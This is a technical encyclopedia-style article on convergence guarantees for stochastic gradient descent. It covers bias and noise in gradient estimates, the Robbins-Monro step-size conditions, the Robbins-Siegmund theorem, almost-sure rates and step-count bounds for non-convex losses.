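# Convergence guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, and how they change when gradients are biased or corrupted

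## Stochastic gradient descent and what it means for it to converge

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a method for minimizing a function in small steps, each based on a noisy estimate of the function's slope. It goes back to a root-finding procedure that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published in 1951, and SGD and its close relatives are now the usual way to train machine-learning models. Its convergence theory covers how near SGD comes to a minimum after a given number of steps, and the conditions the estimates must meet for these guarantees to hold.

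### The update

Suppose a model has d adjustable numbers, its parameters, collected in a vector x, and f_i(x) measures how badly the model does on the i-th of n training examples. The loss is the average

f(x) = (1/n) · (f_1(x) + … + f_n(x)).

The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of f. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length ‖∇f(x)‖ is the steepness in that direction. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from x, again and again. Each step then costs a pass through all n examples, which is a lot to pay for one small move. SGD replaces the gradient with a cheaper random vector g_t, the gradient estimator:

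x_{t+1} = x_t − γ_t g_t,

where γ_t > 0 is the step size, or learning rate. In the simplest version g_t is the gradient of f_i for one example i drawn at random. If every example is equally likely, the average of g_t over the possible draws is exactly ∇f(x_t), and the cost of a step does not depend on n at all.

Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, illustrate the saving in computation with a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. The full gradient now takes ten times as much computation but provides no new information, while a randomly drawn example takes no more computation than before and is just as informative. Real data sets rarely consist of exact copies, but many are redundant enough for the argument to apply.

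A very small example is enough to see the price. Let the data be the two numbers 1 and −1, let the model be a single number x, and let the loss on a data point a be (x − a)²/2. Up to a constant, which changes nothing, the average loss is

f(x) = x²/2,

with gradient x and minimum at 0. SGD works with x − 1 or x + 1, each with probability one half, so its estimate is the true gradient plus noise of variance σ² = 1. (Other noise gives the same loss with another σ².) As long as x lies outside the interval from −1 to 1, both possible steps lead towards the minimum. Inside it, one of them leads away. Bottou and colleagues, who take a similar example from Dimitri Bertsekas, call this the "region of confusion", and use it to explain a pattern common in practice: SGD improves fast at first and slows drastically after one or two passes through the data.

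### Bias, noise and the meaning of "unbiased"

Estimates can go wrong in two ways, which the theory treats very differently. Following Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, write

g_t = ∇f(x_t) + b_t + n_t.

Let E_t stand for the expectation given everything that has happened before the random draw at step t. The bias b_t = E_t[g_t] − ∇f(x_t) is the systematic part of the error, and the noise n_t = g_t − E_t[g_t] is the rest, so that E_t[n_t] = 0 by construction. The estimator is unbiased if b_t = 0, that is, if

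E_t[g_t] = ∇f(x_t).

It has bounded variance if E_t‖n_t‖² ≤ σ² at every point the method might visit.

The subscript on E_t matters because x_t depends on earlier random draws, and an estimator can be right on average over all histories while being wrong in every one. Fresh independent draws rule this out. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, proves in detail that an estimator which is unbiased at each fixed x, and whose randomness is independent of the past, is also unbiased given the past. Without independence, being unbiased at each fixed x does not guarantee being unbiased given the past.

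Most training code shuffles the data and works through it in that order, then reshuffles for the next pass, instead of drawing examples independently. Take the two data points above, start at x_0 = 0 and use γ = 0.1. If the number 1 comes first, SGD moves to 0.1. The second example must then be −1, which gives a gradient estimate of 1.1, while the true gradient is 0.1, so the bias is +1. In the other order, the bias is −1. The bias averages to zero over the two orders, so the shuffled estimate would count as unbiased under a definition without the conditioning, even though, given the past, it is off by 1 in either order.

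Here the error happens to help. Shuffling ends the pass at distance 0.01 from the minimum, while independent draws end it at distance 0.01 or 0.19 with equal probability. For a long time it was unclear whether shuffling is safe in general, because the known proofs required step sizes below a threshold proportional to 1/n, far smaller than those in use. *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, 2026) removed this restriction for losses that are smooth and convex (both terms are defined below). Up to constant factors, its bound is the bound for independent sampling with the noise term multiplied by the smaller of 1 and γnL, where L measures the smoothness, so it is never worse. This required a separate proof because the classical theorems assume b_t = 0 given the past, which a shuffled pass satisfies only at its first step. However, if the goal is to minimize the average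 loss over the whole population from which the data come, the classical analysis does apply during the first pass, because every example is still a fresh draw.

### Assumptions about the shape of the loss

Good gradient estimates are of little use if the gradient at x_t gives no information about the loss a short distance away. Four conditions on f recur in the theory. In the formulas, x and y are arbitrary points, ⟨u, v⟩ is the inner product of u and v, and f* is the infimum of f, the lowest value it reaches or approaches.

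| Condition | Formula | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| L-smooth | ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ | The slope cannot change abruptly |
| Convex | f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ | The graph lies on or above each of its tangents |
| Strongly convex (μ > 0) | f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖y − x‖² | The graph lies on or above a bowl of curvature μ touching it at any point |
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz, PL (μ > 0) | ‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − f*) | The higher the loss, the steeper the ground |

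Nearly every theorem assumes smoothness. The other three conditions are optional, and adding them allows stronger conclusions. The example f(x) = x²/2 satisfies all four, with L = μ = 1.

Strong convexity implies PL. The right-hand side of the strong-convexity inequality is a quadratic in y, whose smallest value is f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2μ). Since f(y) is never below that value, neither is f*, and rearranging gives the PL inequality. The converse is false. Fitting a straight-line model by least squares always gives a PL loss, but if two input features are identical, a whole line of parameter values fits equally well, so the loss is not strongly convex. Some PL functions, such as x² + 3 sin²(x), are not even convex.

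Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz each published the condition in 1963, and Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt named it the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition in 2016. Their retrospective, *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), describes its main drawback, which is that nobody has a simple general test for it. The sum of two PL functions may not be PL. A training loss is a sum over examples, so showing that the loss on each example is PL does not prove that the training loss is.

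### What converges, and in what sense

"SGD converges" can refer to the parameters (x_t approaches a minimizer x*), to the loss (f(x_t) approaches f*) or only to the gradient (‖∇f(x_t)‖ approaches zero). For a smooth, strongly convex function the choice hardly matters, because

μ²‖x − x*‖² ≤ 2μ(f(x) − f*) ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ L²‖x − x*‖²,

and if one of these quantities goes to zero, so do the others. Under PL and smoothness a small gradient still means a loss close to the minimum, and x_t still comes close to the set of minimizers, though which of them it approaches may differ from run to run. Karimi and colleagues give a two-dimensional PL function on which the downhill direction can point away from the solution; exact gradient descent gets there anyway, and its loss shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. Without PL the link between gradient and loss can break. A slope of 0.001 looks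 almost flat, but if it goes on for a million units it descends by a thousand.

Since x_t is random, a theorem must also specify in what sense the error becomes small. Most rates hold in expectation, meaning that they bound the average of f(x_t) − f* over all possible runs. A high-probability result fixes a failure rate p in advance and bounds the error in all but a fraction p of runs. Convergence with probability one, also called almost sure convergence, means that the runs in which the error fails to go to zero have total probability zero. It does not by itself give a rate.

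A bound in expectation also gives a crude high-probability bound by Markov's inequality, because a non-negative error exceeds a hundred times its mean with probability at most 1/100. But convergence in expectation does not imply convergence with probability one, nor the reverse. Suppose the error at step t equals 1 with probability 1/t, independently of the other steps, and 0 otherwise. Its mean goes to zero, yet with probability one it equals 1 infinitely often. If instead the error equals t² with probability 1/t² and 0 otherwise, its mean is 1 at every step, yet with probability one it is zero from some step onward. Bottou and colleagues work in expectation throughout because, they argue, the extra machinery adds little insight into why the method converges. That choice is reasonable for studying rates, but a guarantee about the average over runs is less reassuring to someone who will train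 one large model only once.

Convergence theorems also differ in which iterate they cover. Non-convex results usually bound the average of E‖∇f(x_t)‖² over the whole run. Ajalloeian and Stich note that this average equals the expected squared gradient norm at an iterate picked uniformly at random, and that it is at least as large as the smallest value in the run. A bound on the average does not guarantee that the last iterate, which people normally keep, has a small gradient.

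### Why non-convex theory settles for small gradients

Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which the standard theorems guarantee only an ε-stationary point. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a point where the gradient norm is at most ε. Such a point may be near a minimum, a saddle (where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others), or even a maximum.

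Analyses settle for a small gradient because getting close to the global minimum is infeasible in the worst case. Suppose a function on a cube is level everywhere except for one smooth dip, a tenth as wide as the cube in each direction. In d dimensions the dip could be in any of 10^d places, and the gradient is zero everywhere outside it, so it gives no hint of where the dip is. The search is already hopeless at d = 100, and models have far more parameters than that. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin made this argument rigorous. They showed that the number of evaluations needed to get close to the global minimum grows exponentially with the dimension in the worst case, even for an algorithm that receives exact derivatives, as Carmon and colleagues recount in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017). By contrast, SGD can reach a small gradient in a number of steps whose bound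 does not involve d.

Real losses are presumably easier to optimize than the worst case. One general result for exact gradient descent points in this direction. From a random start, with a small enough constant step size and suitable regularity, the method avoids with probability one every saddle that has a direction of strictly negative curvature. Weissmann warns that this result concerns the limit. It does not bound how long the method may spend near a saddle before leaving.

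### The descent inequality

Most of the proofs start from a single inequality, which bounds the expected loss after one step. It begins with smoothness. Walk in a straight line from x to y. The change in f is the integral of the slope along the way,

f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇f(x + s(y − x)), y − x⟩ ds.

Replace the gradient inside the integral with its value at the starting point. At the fraction s of the way, smoothness limits the resulting error to Ls‖y − x‖², and the integral of s from 0 to 1 is 1/2. Hence

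f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

Now let x be x_t and let y be the next point, x_t − γ_t g_t:

f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − γ_t⟨∇f(x_t), g_t⟩ + (Lγ_t²/2)‖g_t‖².

This holds in every run, for any vector g_t whatever, however it came about. Probability enters when one takes the expectation given the past. At that moment x_t is a known point, and so is γ_t if the step size does not depend on the new draw. In the middle term the noise averages out, which leaves ∇f(x_t) + b_t in place of g_t. In the last term the expected square splits into ‖∇f(x_t) + b_t‖² plus E_t‖n_t‖², again because the noise has mean zero. The result is the descent inequality for a general estimate:

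E_t[f(x_{t+1})] ≤ f(x_t) − γ_t‖∇f(x_t)‖² − γ_t⟨∇f(x_t), b_t⟩ + (Lγ_t²/2)(‖∇f(x_t) + b_t‖² + E_t‖n_t‖²).

The cross term ⟨∇f(x_t), b_t⟩ is the dangerous one. If the bias points against the gradient and is as long as the gradient, it cancels the expected progress completely. Unbiasedness sets b_t to zero and removes the term. Bounded variance then replaces E_t‖n_t‖² with σ², and this is the only place where the variance enters. What is left is

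E_t[f(x_{t+1})] ≤ f(x_t) − γ_t(1 − Lγ_t/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖² + Lγ_t²σ²/2.

If γ_t ≤ 1/L, the bracket is at least 1/2, and the inequality takes the form in which most proofs use it:

E_t[f(x_{t+1})] ≤ f(x_t) − (γ_t/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖² + Lγ_t²σ²/2.

The progress is proportional to γ_t, and the damage from noise is proportional to γ_t². Halving the step size halves the progress but quarters the damage, so a small enough step makes progress in expectation wherever the gradient is not zero. The cross term with the bias is proportional to γ_t, like the progress, so smaller steps do not reduce it relative to the progress. Ajalloeian and Stich derive a modified inequality for biased gradients.

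For f(x) = x²/2 with noise variance exactly σ² and no bias, the inequality before the simplification holds with equality, as squaring the update x_{t+1} = (1 − γ)x_t − γn_t and taking expectations shows. The expected loss falls when x_t² is larger than γσ²/(2 − γ) and rises when it is smaller. With γ = 0.1 and σ² = 1, this threshold is at a distance of about 0.23 from the minimum. The mean of x_t shrinks by a tenth at every step and goes to zero, but x_t does not settle, and its root-mean-square distance from the minimum stays close to 0.23 however long the run.

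## Decreasing step sizes and convergence with probability one

With a constant step size, SGD on f(x) = x²/2 keeps fluctuating around the minimum. The classical remedy is to shrink the steps over time. Robbins and Monro introduced it in *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (1951) for a slightly different problem, solving M(x) = α when the function M is unknown and every measurement of it is noisy. Their main example comes from bioassay. An experimenter wants to find the dose at which a given fraction α of subjects responds, but a trial at dose x shows only whether one subject responded (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). Here M(x) is the probability of a response at dose x.

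### Robbins and Monro's argument

Their rule corrects the dose after each reading:

x_{t+1} = x_t + γ_t(α − Y_t).

If α = 1/2, a response lowers the next dose by γ_t/2 and a non-response raises it by the same amount. Setting α = 0 and replacing Y_t with a noisy measurement of the derivative f′(x_t) gives SGD in one dimension.

Suppose that M never decreases and has a positive slope at its root x*. Write e_t for the mean squared error E(x_t − x*)². Squaring the update and taking expectations gives

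e_{t+1} = e_t − 2γ_t D_t + γ_t² V_t,

where D_t = E[(x_t − x*)(M(x_t) − α)] measures the pull towards the root and V_t = E(Y_t − α)² measures the size of the corrections. D_t is never negative, because M lies above α to the right of the root and below it to the left. Robbins and Monro assume that no reading ever exceeds a constant C in absolute value, so V_t is at most (C + |α|)². If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, the terms γ_t²V_t add only a finite amount to the error over the whole run. Since e_t cannot fall below zero, the sum of γ_t D_t must be finite too, and it follows that e_t approaches a limit.

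That limit could still be positive. To rule this out, Robbins and Monro use the bounded readings again. After t steps, x_t is at most R_t from the root, where R_t is the initial distance plus (C + |α|) times the sum of the steps so far. Within that range the pull is at least proportional to the distance divided by R_t, so D_t ≥ K e_t/R_t for some constant K > 0 once t is large. If e_t stayed above a positive level, the sum of γ_t D_t would be at least a constant times the sum of γ_t/R_t. Robbins and Monro require the sum of γ_t/(γ_1 + … + γ_{t−1}) to be infinite, which makes this impossible. Their requirement is equivalent to the step sizes having an infinite sum. If they do, and S_t is the sum of the first t steps, the terms from N + 1 to T add up to at least (S_T − S_N)/S_T, which for any N comes close to 1 when T is large enough.

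The result is that x_t converges to the root in mean square, which implies that x_t is close to the root with probability approaching one. Robbins and Monro called their restrictions "severe". If the readings were unbounded, a single one could move x_t any distance, and the bound R_t would no longer hold. They wrote that they did not know whether a bounded M and readings with bounded variance would be enough.

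It does suffice, as Wolfowitz (1952) proved a year later in *On the Stochastic Approximation Method of Robbins and Monro*. Robbins and Monro had also asked whether M needs to be monotone, or whether it is enough that M lies below α to the left of the root and above α to the right. Wolfowitz found a counterexample to the weaker condition. A simple case without noise shows what can go wrong. Suppose the root is at 0 and M(x) − α equals x − 1 for x between 1 and 2, and 1 at every other positive x, including x = 1. If the rule starts from 2 with step sizes smaller than 1, each update multiplies the distance to the point 1 by 1 − γ_t. The iterates never get past that point, and if the step sizes have an infinite sum, they converge to it, even though M(1) = α + 1.

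*Approximation Methods which Converge with Probability one* (Blum, 1954) strengthened the conclusion to convergence with probability one, under weaker conditions than Wolfowitz's. *On a Stochastic Approximation Method* (Chung, 1954) determined how fast the moments of the error shrink for suitable step sizes, and when the rescaled error becomes normally distributed.

### What the two step-size conditions do

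Two conditions on the steps have carried the names of Robbins and Monro ever since:

Σγ_t = ∞ and Σγ_t² < ∞.

If the step sizes γ_t have an infinite sum, SGD can cover any distance to the minimum. If their squares have a finite sum, the total variance added by the noise is limited. For f(x) = x²/2 and independent noise n_t with variance equal to σ², the update is x_{t+1} = (1 − γ_t)x_t − γ_t n_t, and we can calculate exactly what happens when both conditions hold and when one of them fails.

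Take γ_t = 1/t, starting at t = 1. Both conditions hold. Multiplying the update by t gives t·x_{t+1} = (t − 1)x_t − n_t, so

x_{t+1} = −(n_1 + … + n_t)/t.

The SGD iterate is the running mean of the noise, up to sign, so its mean squared error after t steps is σ²/t. The starting point has no influence because the first step has size 1 and cancels it. For the two data points 1 and −1, SGD averages the examples drawn so far.

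With γ_t = 1/t², starting at t = 2, the squares have a finite sum, but so do the steps themselves, which add up to about 0.64. Without noise, each step multiplies x by 1 − 1/t². The product of these factors from t = 2 to T is (T + 1)/(2T), which approaches 1/2, so SGD stalls halfway between its starting point and the minimum. Noise also shifts the stopping point by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.2σ, and the later steps are too small to correct it.

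A constant step of 0.1 fails in the opposite way. The sum of the steps is infinite, but so is the sum of their squares. The mean squared error obeys e_{t+1} = 0.81e_t + 0.01σ² and settles at the threshold found earlier, γσ²/(2 − γ), which is about 0.053 for σ = 1. A step of 0.01 would lower the threshold to about 0.005, but the gap between the error and the threshold would shrink by only 2 percent per step instead of 19.

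The condition on the squares is not always necessary. With γ_t = 1/√t, the squares sum to infinity, but the mean squared error on the quadratic still goes to zero, roughly as σ²/(2√t). Weissmann shows for the same example that steps proportional to 1/t^ν cannot reduce the mean squared error below order 1/t^ν.

Convergence with probability one is more demanding. Let the noise at step t be +1/γ_t or −1/γ_t, each with probability γ_t²/2, and zero otherwise, independently of the other steps. Its mean is zero and its variance is 1, as the theory requires. Each nonzero noise value, or shock, moves x by exactly 1. If the squares of the steps have an infinite sum, the second Borel-Cantelli lemma implies that infinitely many shocks occur with probability one, so x_t cannot converge. If the sum is finite, only finitely many shocks occur with probability one. A theorem whose only assumptions about the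 noise are zero mean and bounded variance must therefore require the squares of the steps to have a finite sum.

### The Robbins-Siegmund theorem

Modern proofs of convergence with probability one mostly go through a theorem that Robbins published with David Siegmund in 1971. Let Z_t, A_t, B_t and C_t be non-negative random quantities whose values are known at time t, and suppose that

E_t[Z_{t+1}] ≤ (1 + A_t)Z_t + B_t − C_t.

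If ΣA_t and ΣB_t are finite with probability one, then Z_t converges to a finite limit and ΣC_t is finite, both with probability one. In applications, Z_t measures the error, C_t is the expected progress, and A_t and B_t are disturbances.

When A_t and B_t are zero, Z_t is a non-negative supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its present one. Joseph Doob proved that such processes converge with probability one. His argument can be explained by treating Z_t as a share price. A trader who buys whenever the price is below a and sells whenever it has risen above b earns at least b − a on each completed round trip. A share still unsold at the end can have lost at most a, because the price cannot fall below zero. Since the expected price never rises, the trader cannot profit on average, so the expected number of round trips is at most a/(b − a). With probability one,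 the price therefore rises across any given interval only finitely often. A process that kept oscillating would cross some interval infinitely often, so Z_t must converge.

Weissmann reduces the general case to Doob's theorem in two steps. The first step divides Z_t by the product of all earlier factors 1 + A_i, which removes A_t from the inequality. The product stays finite because it is at most the exponential of ΣA_i. The second step adds all the progress so far to the rescaled Z_t and subtracts all the disturbances so far. The result is a supermartingale, but it may be negative, so the proof freezes the process just before the accumulated disturbances exceed a level m. The frozen process never falls below −m, so it converges by Doob's theorem. The total disturbance is finite by assumption in almost every run, so for a large enough m the freeze never happens and the unfrozen process converges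 too. Adding back the accumulated disturbances, which also converge, shows that the rescaled Z_t plus the accumulated progress converges. The accumulated progress is therefore bounded, and since it never decreases, it converges, so Z_t must converge too.

For SGD with unbiased estimates, the descent inequality already has the required form. Set

Z_t = f(x_t) − f*, A_t = 0, B_t = Lγ_t²σ²/2, C_t = (γ_t/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖².

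The condition on the squares makes ΣB_t finite and also brings γ_t below 1/L eventually, as this form of the inequality needs. Convexity plays no part. The theorem then gives two facts about almost every run: the loss converges to some finite value, and

Σγ_t‖∇f(x_t)‖² < ∞.

The sum of γ_t times the squared gradient norm is finite. If the gradient norm stayed above some ε > 0 from a certain time on, this sum would be at least ε²Σγ_t over the remaining steps, which is infinite because the step sizes have an infinite sum. So the gradient norm must fall below every positive level infinitely often. If f also satisfies the PL condition, C_t is at least μγ_t Z_t, and the same argument shows that the loss converges to f*. The factor A_t is useful when the variance grows with the loss, a case Weissmann covers in the same proof.

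### From a recurring small gradient to a vanishing one

If the loss is bounded below and the noise has bounded variance, a short argument shows that a gradient norm that keeps returning to small values cannot keep leaving them forever. This does not follow immediately from the finite sum above, because brief excursions could add very little to it.

Suppose the gradient norm climbs from ε/2 to ε. By smoothness, x_t must move at least ε/(2L) during the climb. The accumulated noise Σγ_t n_t has total variance at most σ²Σγ_t², so it converges with probability one and contributes little to this movement late in the run. Nearly all the movement must then come from the gradient steps, each of which covers at most γ_t ε. The step sizes during the climb therefore add up to about 1/(2L) or more, and the climb adds roughly ε²/(8L) to Σγ_t‖∇f(x_t)‖². Because that sum is finite, only finitely many such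 climbs can occur, so the gradient converges to zero.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors*, proved a much stronger result that lets the noise variance grow in proportion to 1 + ‖∇f(x_t)‖² and does not require f to be bounded below. If f is L-smooth, the noise has mean zero given the past, and the step sizes satisfy the two conditions, then with probability one either f(x_t) goes to minus infinity, or f(x_t) converges to a finite value and ∇f(x_t) converges to zero. Earlier proofs based on descent assumed that the loss was bounded below. Some also required bounded gradients or iterates, or showed only that the gradient becomes small infinitely often.

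The Robbins-Siegmund theorem requires a non-negative quantity, so it cannot be applied to f(x_t) − f* when f has no lower bound. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis instead fix a threshold δ and start an interval whenever the gradient norm reaches it. The interval lasts until its step sizes add up to a fixed amount, or until the gradient norm has halved or doubled. Dividing the noise by the gradient norm at the start of the interval gives it bounded variance again, so its accumulated effect converges. Late in the run, noise therefore cannot end an interval early, and each interval lowers f by at least a fixed amount that depends on δ. Outside the intervals, f can increase by only a finite total amount, so infinitely many intervals would drive f to minus infinity. If f does not go to minus infinity, the gradient norm eventually stays below δ, and because δ was arbitrary, the gradient converges to zero.

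Training losses are usually non-negative, so in machine learning, not having to assume a lower bound matters less than the condition on the variance. When SGD draws one example at random, the noise condition holds if each example's gradient norm is at most C + D‖∇f(x)‖ for some constants C and D. Linear least squares always satisfies this, even though its gradient variance can be unbounded. The same paper also has a theorem for deterministic errors, which belongs with the analysis of bias.

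### Where the iterates end up

A stationary point need not be a minimum, so the loss may settle at a high value, and that value can differ from run to run. The parameter x_t need not converge. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Revisited* (Louzi, 2024) gives the example f(x) = ln(1 + e^(−x)), the logistic loss on a single training example. Its slope approaches zero only as x goes to infinity, so SGD drives the gradient to zero while x_t grows without bound.

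Such an escape is impossible if f(x) tends to infinity in every direction, as it does when a penalty on large parameters is added to a non-negative loss. Louzi proves that the iterates then stay bounded with probability one and that all their limit points are stationary. These limit points form a connected set. If the stationary points are isolated, or at least countable, the set contains only one point, and x_t converges to it. Overparameterized models often have whole curves or surfaces of minimizers, which are uncountable. In that case the proof does not rule out that x_t drifts along such a surface forever, even though the loss converges.

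### Steps that shrink more slowly

Steps proportional to 1/√t are popular because they give nearly the best finite-time rates for general losses, but the classical theorems do not cover them. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, Jin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) consider steps that never increase and relax the condition Σγ_t² < ∞ to Σγ_t^p < ∞ for some p > 2. This allows 1/t^q for every q above 1/p, including 1/√t. They prove that the loss converges with probability one to its value at some stationary point and, under a further assumption, that the gradient converges to zero.

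The shocks of size 1/γ_t described above show that another assumption must replace the dropped condition. Jin and colleagues bound the p-th moment of the gradient estimate wherever the loss is below a certain level. With γ_t = 1/√t, the p-th moment of those shocks is t^(p/2 − 1), which grows without limit, so this assumption excludes them. The result on the gradient also requires a bound on a moment of order 2p − 2 near stationary values. The loss must also tend to infinity in every direction, and points with small gradients must have bounded loss. More strangely, f must be d times differentiable, where d is the number of parameters. The proof needs this for Sard's theorem, which implies that the values of f at stationary points contain no interval. A network built from smooth functions meets the requirement even with a billion parameters, but one with kinks, such as those from the common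 ReLU activation, does not. Earlier work by Mertikopoulos and colleagues covered similar steps, but only for losses with bounded gradients and with moment bounds that hold everywhere.

Some methods violate summability for a different reason. Their disturbance is proportional to γ_t instead of γ_t²:

E_t[Z_{t+1}] ≤ (1 − aγ_t)Z_t + cγ_t, with a, c > 0.

Under the Robbins-Monro conditions the disturbances cγ_t now have an infinite sum, so the most one can expect is that Z_t approaches the interval from 0 to c/a, at whose upper end the disturbance and the contraction balance. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, show that even this can fail. In their counterexample γ_t = (t + 1)^(−3/4), and at each step Z_t receives an extra (t + 1)^(1/4) with probability 1/(t + 1). The average addition is exactly γ_t, but ever larger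 additions keep occurring, so Z_t is unbounded in almost every run. If the change in one step is at most a constant times γ_t(Z_t + 1), Z_t approaches the interval with probability one, and under slightly stronger conditions on the steps they also obtain a convergence rate. They apply the result to Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, with linear function approximation. A persistent bias in SGD also produces a disturbance of order γ_t, through the cross term in the descent inequality.

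### Rates that hold in almost every run

The Robbins-Siegmund theorem proves that a limit exists but doesn't show how soon the process gets near it, and in general no formula can. For example, a sequence that starts at 1, never increases and never falls below 0 may stay at 1 for any length of time before it drops. But it can drop by 0.1 at most ten times, so among eleven successive stretches of any chosen length, at least one contains no drop of that size. *A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem* (2024), by Morenikeji Neri and Thomas Powell, gives this weaker kind of guarantee. It bounds how far one must look to find a long stretch in which the process is nearly constant, though the process may still move later. Neri, Pischke and Powell (2025), in *An Abstract Effective Convergence Theorem for Stochastic Processes*, note that no stronger guarantee is possible without further assumptions.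 They obtain explicit convergence rates, both on average and with probability one, when any point that nearly solves the problem must lie within a quantified distance of a solution.

For SGD, the finite sum Σγ_t‖∇f(x_t)‖² implies a convergence rate, because the smallest squared gradient norm so far is at most this sum divided by the sum of the steps so far. With steps slightly smaller than 1/√t, the smallest squared gradient norm therefore falls almost as fast as 1/√t with probability one. For strongly convex losses, Weissmann obtains rates arbitrarily close to 1/t by multiplying the excess loss by a power of t and applying the Robbins-Siegmund theorem to the product.

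Convex losses without strong convexity were harder to analyze. In *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD*, Ou, Paudice and Wang (2026) determined the best exponents for the last iterate when only the second moments of the gradient estimates are controlled. The table gives the known rates up to logarithmic factors. "Nearly" means that suitable step sizes achieve any exponent smaller than the one given.

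| Loss | What converges | Rate with probability one | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, strongly convex | Excess loss, last iterate | Nearly t^(−1) | Weissmann |
| Smooth, convex | Excess loss, weighted average of iterates | Nearly t^(−1/2) | Sebbouh and colleagues, as reported by Ou and colleagues |
| Smooth, convex, zero gradient at a minimizer | Excess loss, last iterate | t^(−1/3) | Ou and colleagues |
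| Convex and non-smooth, or constrained with no zero gradient at a minimizer | Excess loss, last iterate | t^(−1/4) | Ou and colleagues |
| Smooth, non-convex | Smallest squared gradient norm so far | Nearly t^(−1/2) | Weissmann |

The third row covers every unconstrained smooth convex problem that has a minimizer. For these problems, the last iterate achieves a rate of about t^(−1/2) in expectation if the noise has bounded variance. Ignoring constants, that is 0.001 after a million steps, compared with 0.01 for t^(−1/3).

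A rough calculation reproduces the exponents. Suppose the loss has a very flat direction, along which it falls by ε over a distance of 1. The slope is then about ε, so covering that distance takes step sizes that add up to about 1/ε. After t steps of size γ, the excess loss can therefore still be about 1/(γt). In another direction, bounded variance allows gradient noise of size √t with probability 1/t at each step, so noise this large is likely to occur at least once in t steps. It moves x by γ√t. If the loss is quadratic in that direction, this adds about γ²t to the loss. Setting this equal to 1/(γt) gives γ = t^(−2/3) and an excess loss of t^(−1/3). If a constraint holds the minimizer at a boundary where the slope is nonzero, the added loss is proportional to the displacement itself, and the same balance gives t^(−1/4). The expected added loss at a fixed time is only about γ, because such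 large noise is unlikely to have occurred recently, and balancing γ with 1/(γt) gives t^(−1/2).

To prove this, Ou and colleagues spread a finite variance over shocks of ever larger size, so that harmful ones recur forever. Their lower bounds mean that, with probability one, the error exceeds the stated rate, reduced by any power of log t, at infinitely many steps, though these steps may be rare. Someone can therefore rely on the better rate in expectation if they fix the stopping time in advance, but not if they need every iterate from some point on to be good.

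Lighter tails remove the obstacle. Suppose a high-probability bound grows only with a power of log(1/p), where p is the failure probability. One can then choose failure probabilities whose sum over all steps is finite, and the bound worsens by at most logarithmic factors. The lower bounds hold for all deterministic step sizes below a fixed bound, and for adaptive step sizes that depend only on the past. They generally do not apply to gradient clipping, because its effective step size depends on the gradient estimate it multiplies.

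## How many steps SGD needs, and why no method does better in the worst case

A guarantee that SGD converges in the limit is of little help when training is limited to a million steps. The descent inequality also gives bounds for a fixed number of steps T. For smooth losses that need not be convex, the derivation takes only a few lines.

### The bound for non-convex losses

Use a constant step size γ ≤ 1/L, take expectations in the descent inequality and move the gradient to the left:

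(γ/2) E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ E[f(x_t)] − E[f(x_{t+1})] + Lγ²σ²/2.

Now add this up for t = 0 to T − 1. All the losses cancel except the first and the last, whose difference is at most Δ. Dividing by γT/2 gives

(1/T) Σ E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(γT) + γLσ².

The first term is what remains of the bad starting point, and a longer run or a larger step reduces it. The second comes from the noise. It does not depend on T, so only a smaller step reduces it. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at γ = √(2Δ/(LTσ²)), provided this is at most 1/L. The bound is then √(8ΔLσ²/T), and bringing it down to ε² takes

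T = 8ΔLσ²/ε⁴ steps.

Suppose Δ = L = σ = 1. Reaching a gradient norm of 0.1 takes 80,000 steps at γ = 0.005, with each of the two terms contributing 0.005 to the squared norm of 0.01. Reaching a norm of 0.01 takes 10,000 times as many steps, 800 million, at γ = 0.00005. Without noise, 200 steps at γ = 1 would guarantee a norm of 0.1.

Averaging B gradient estimates at every step divides the variance by B. As long as noise dominates, this also divides the number of steps needed by B, so the total number of estimates stays the same. Several workers can compute the estimates for each step at once.

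A step size twice as large or half as large as the best one raises the bound by only 25 percent, and one ten times larger or smaller raises it about fivefold. Choosing γ requires knowing T in advance. Weissmann also analyzes the steps 1/(L√(t+1)), which do not depend on T, and his bound for them is worse by a factor of log T.

### Choosing an iterate at random

At least one iterate has a squared gradient norm no larger than the average, but we don't know which one. With σ = 1, estimating a single gradient to within 0.1 takes about 100 samples, so checking all 80,000 iterates would take about 8 million. Ghadimi and Lan (2013) avoid this search in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* by picking the output at random from the iterates, so the bound on the average applies to the output's expected squared gradient norm. With step sizes γ_t, they pick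 x_t with probability proportional to 2γ_t − Lγ_t², which makes every iterate equally likely when the step size is constant.

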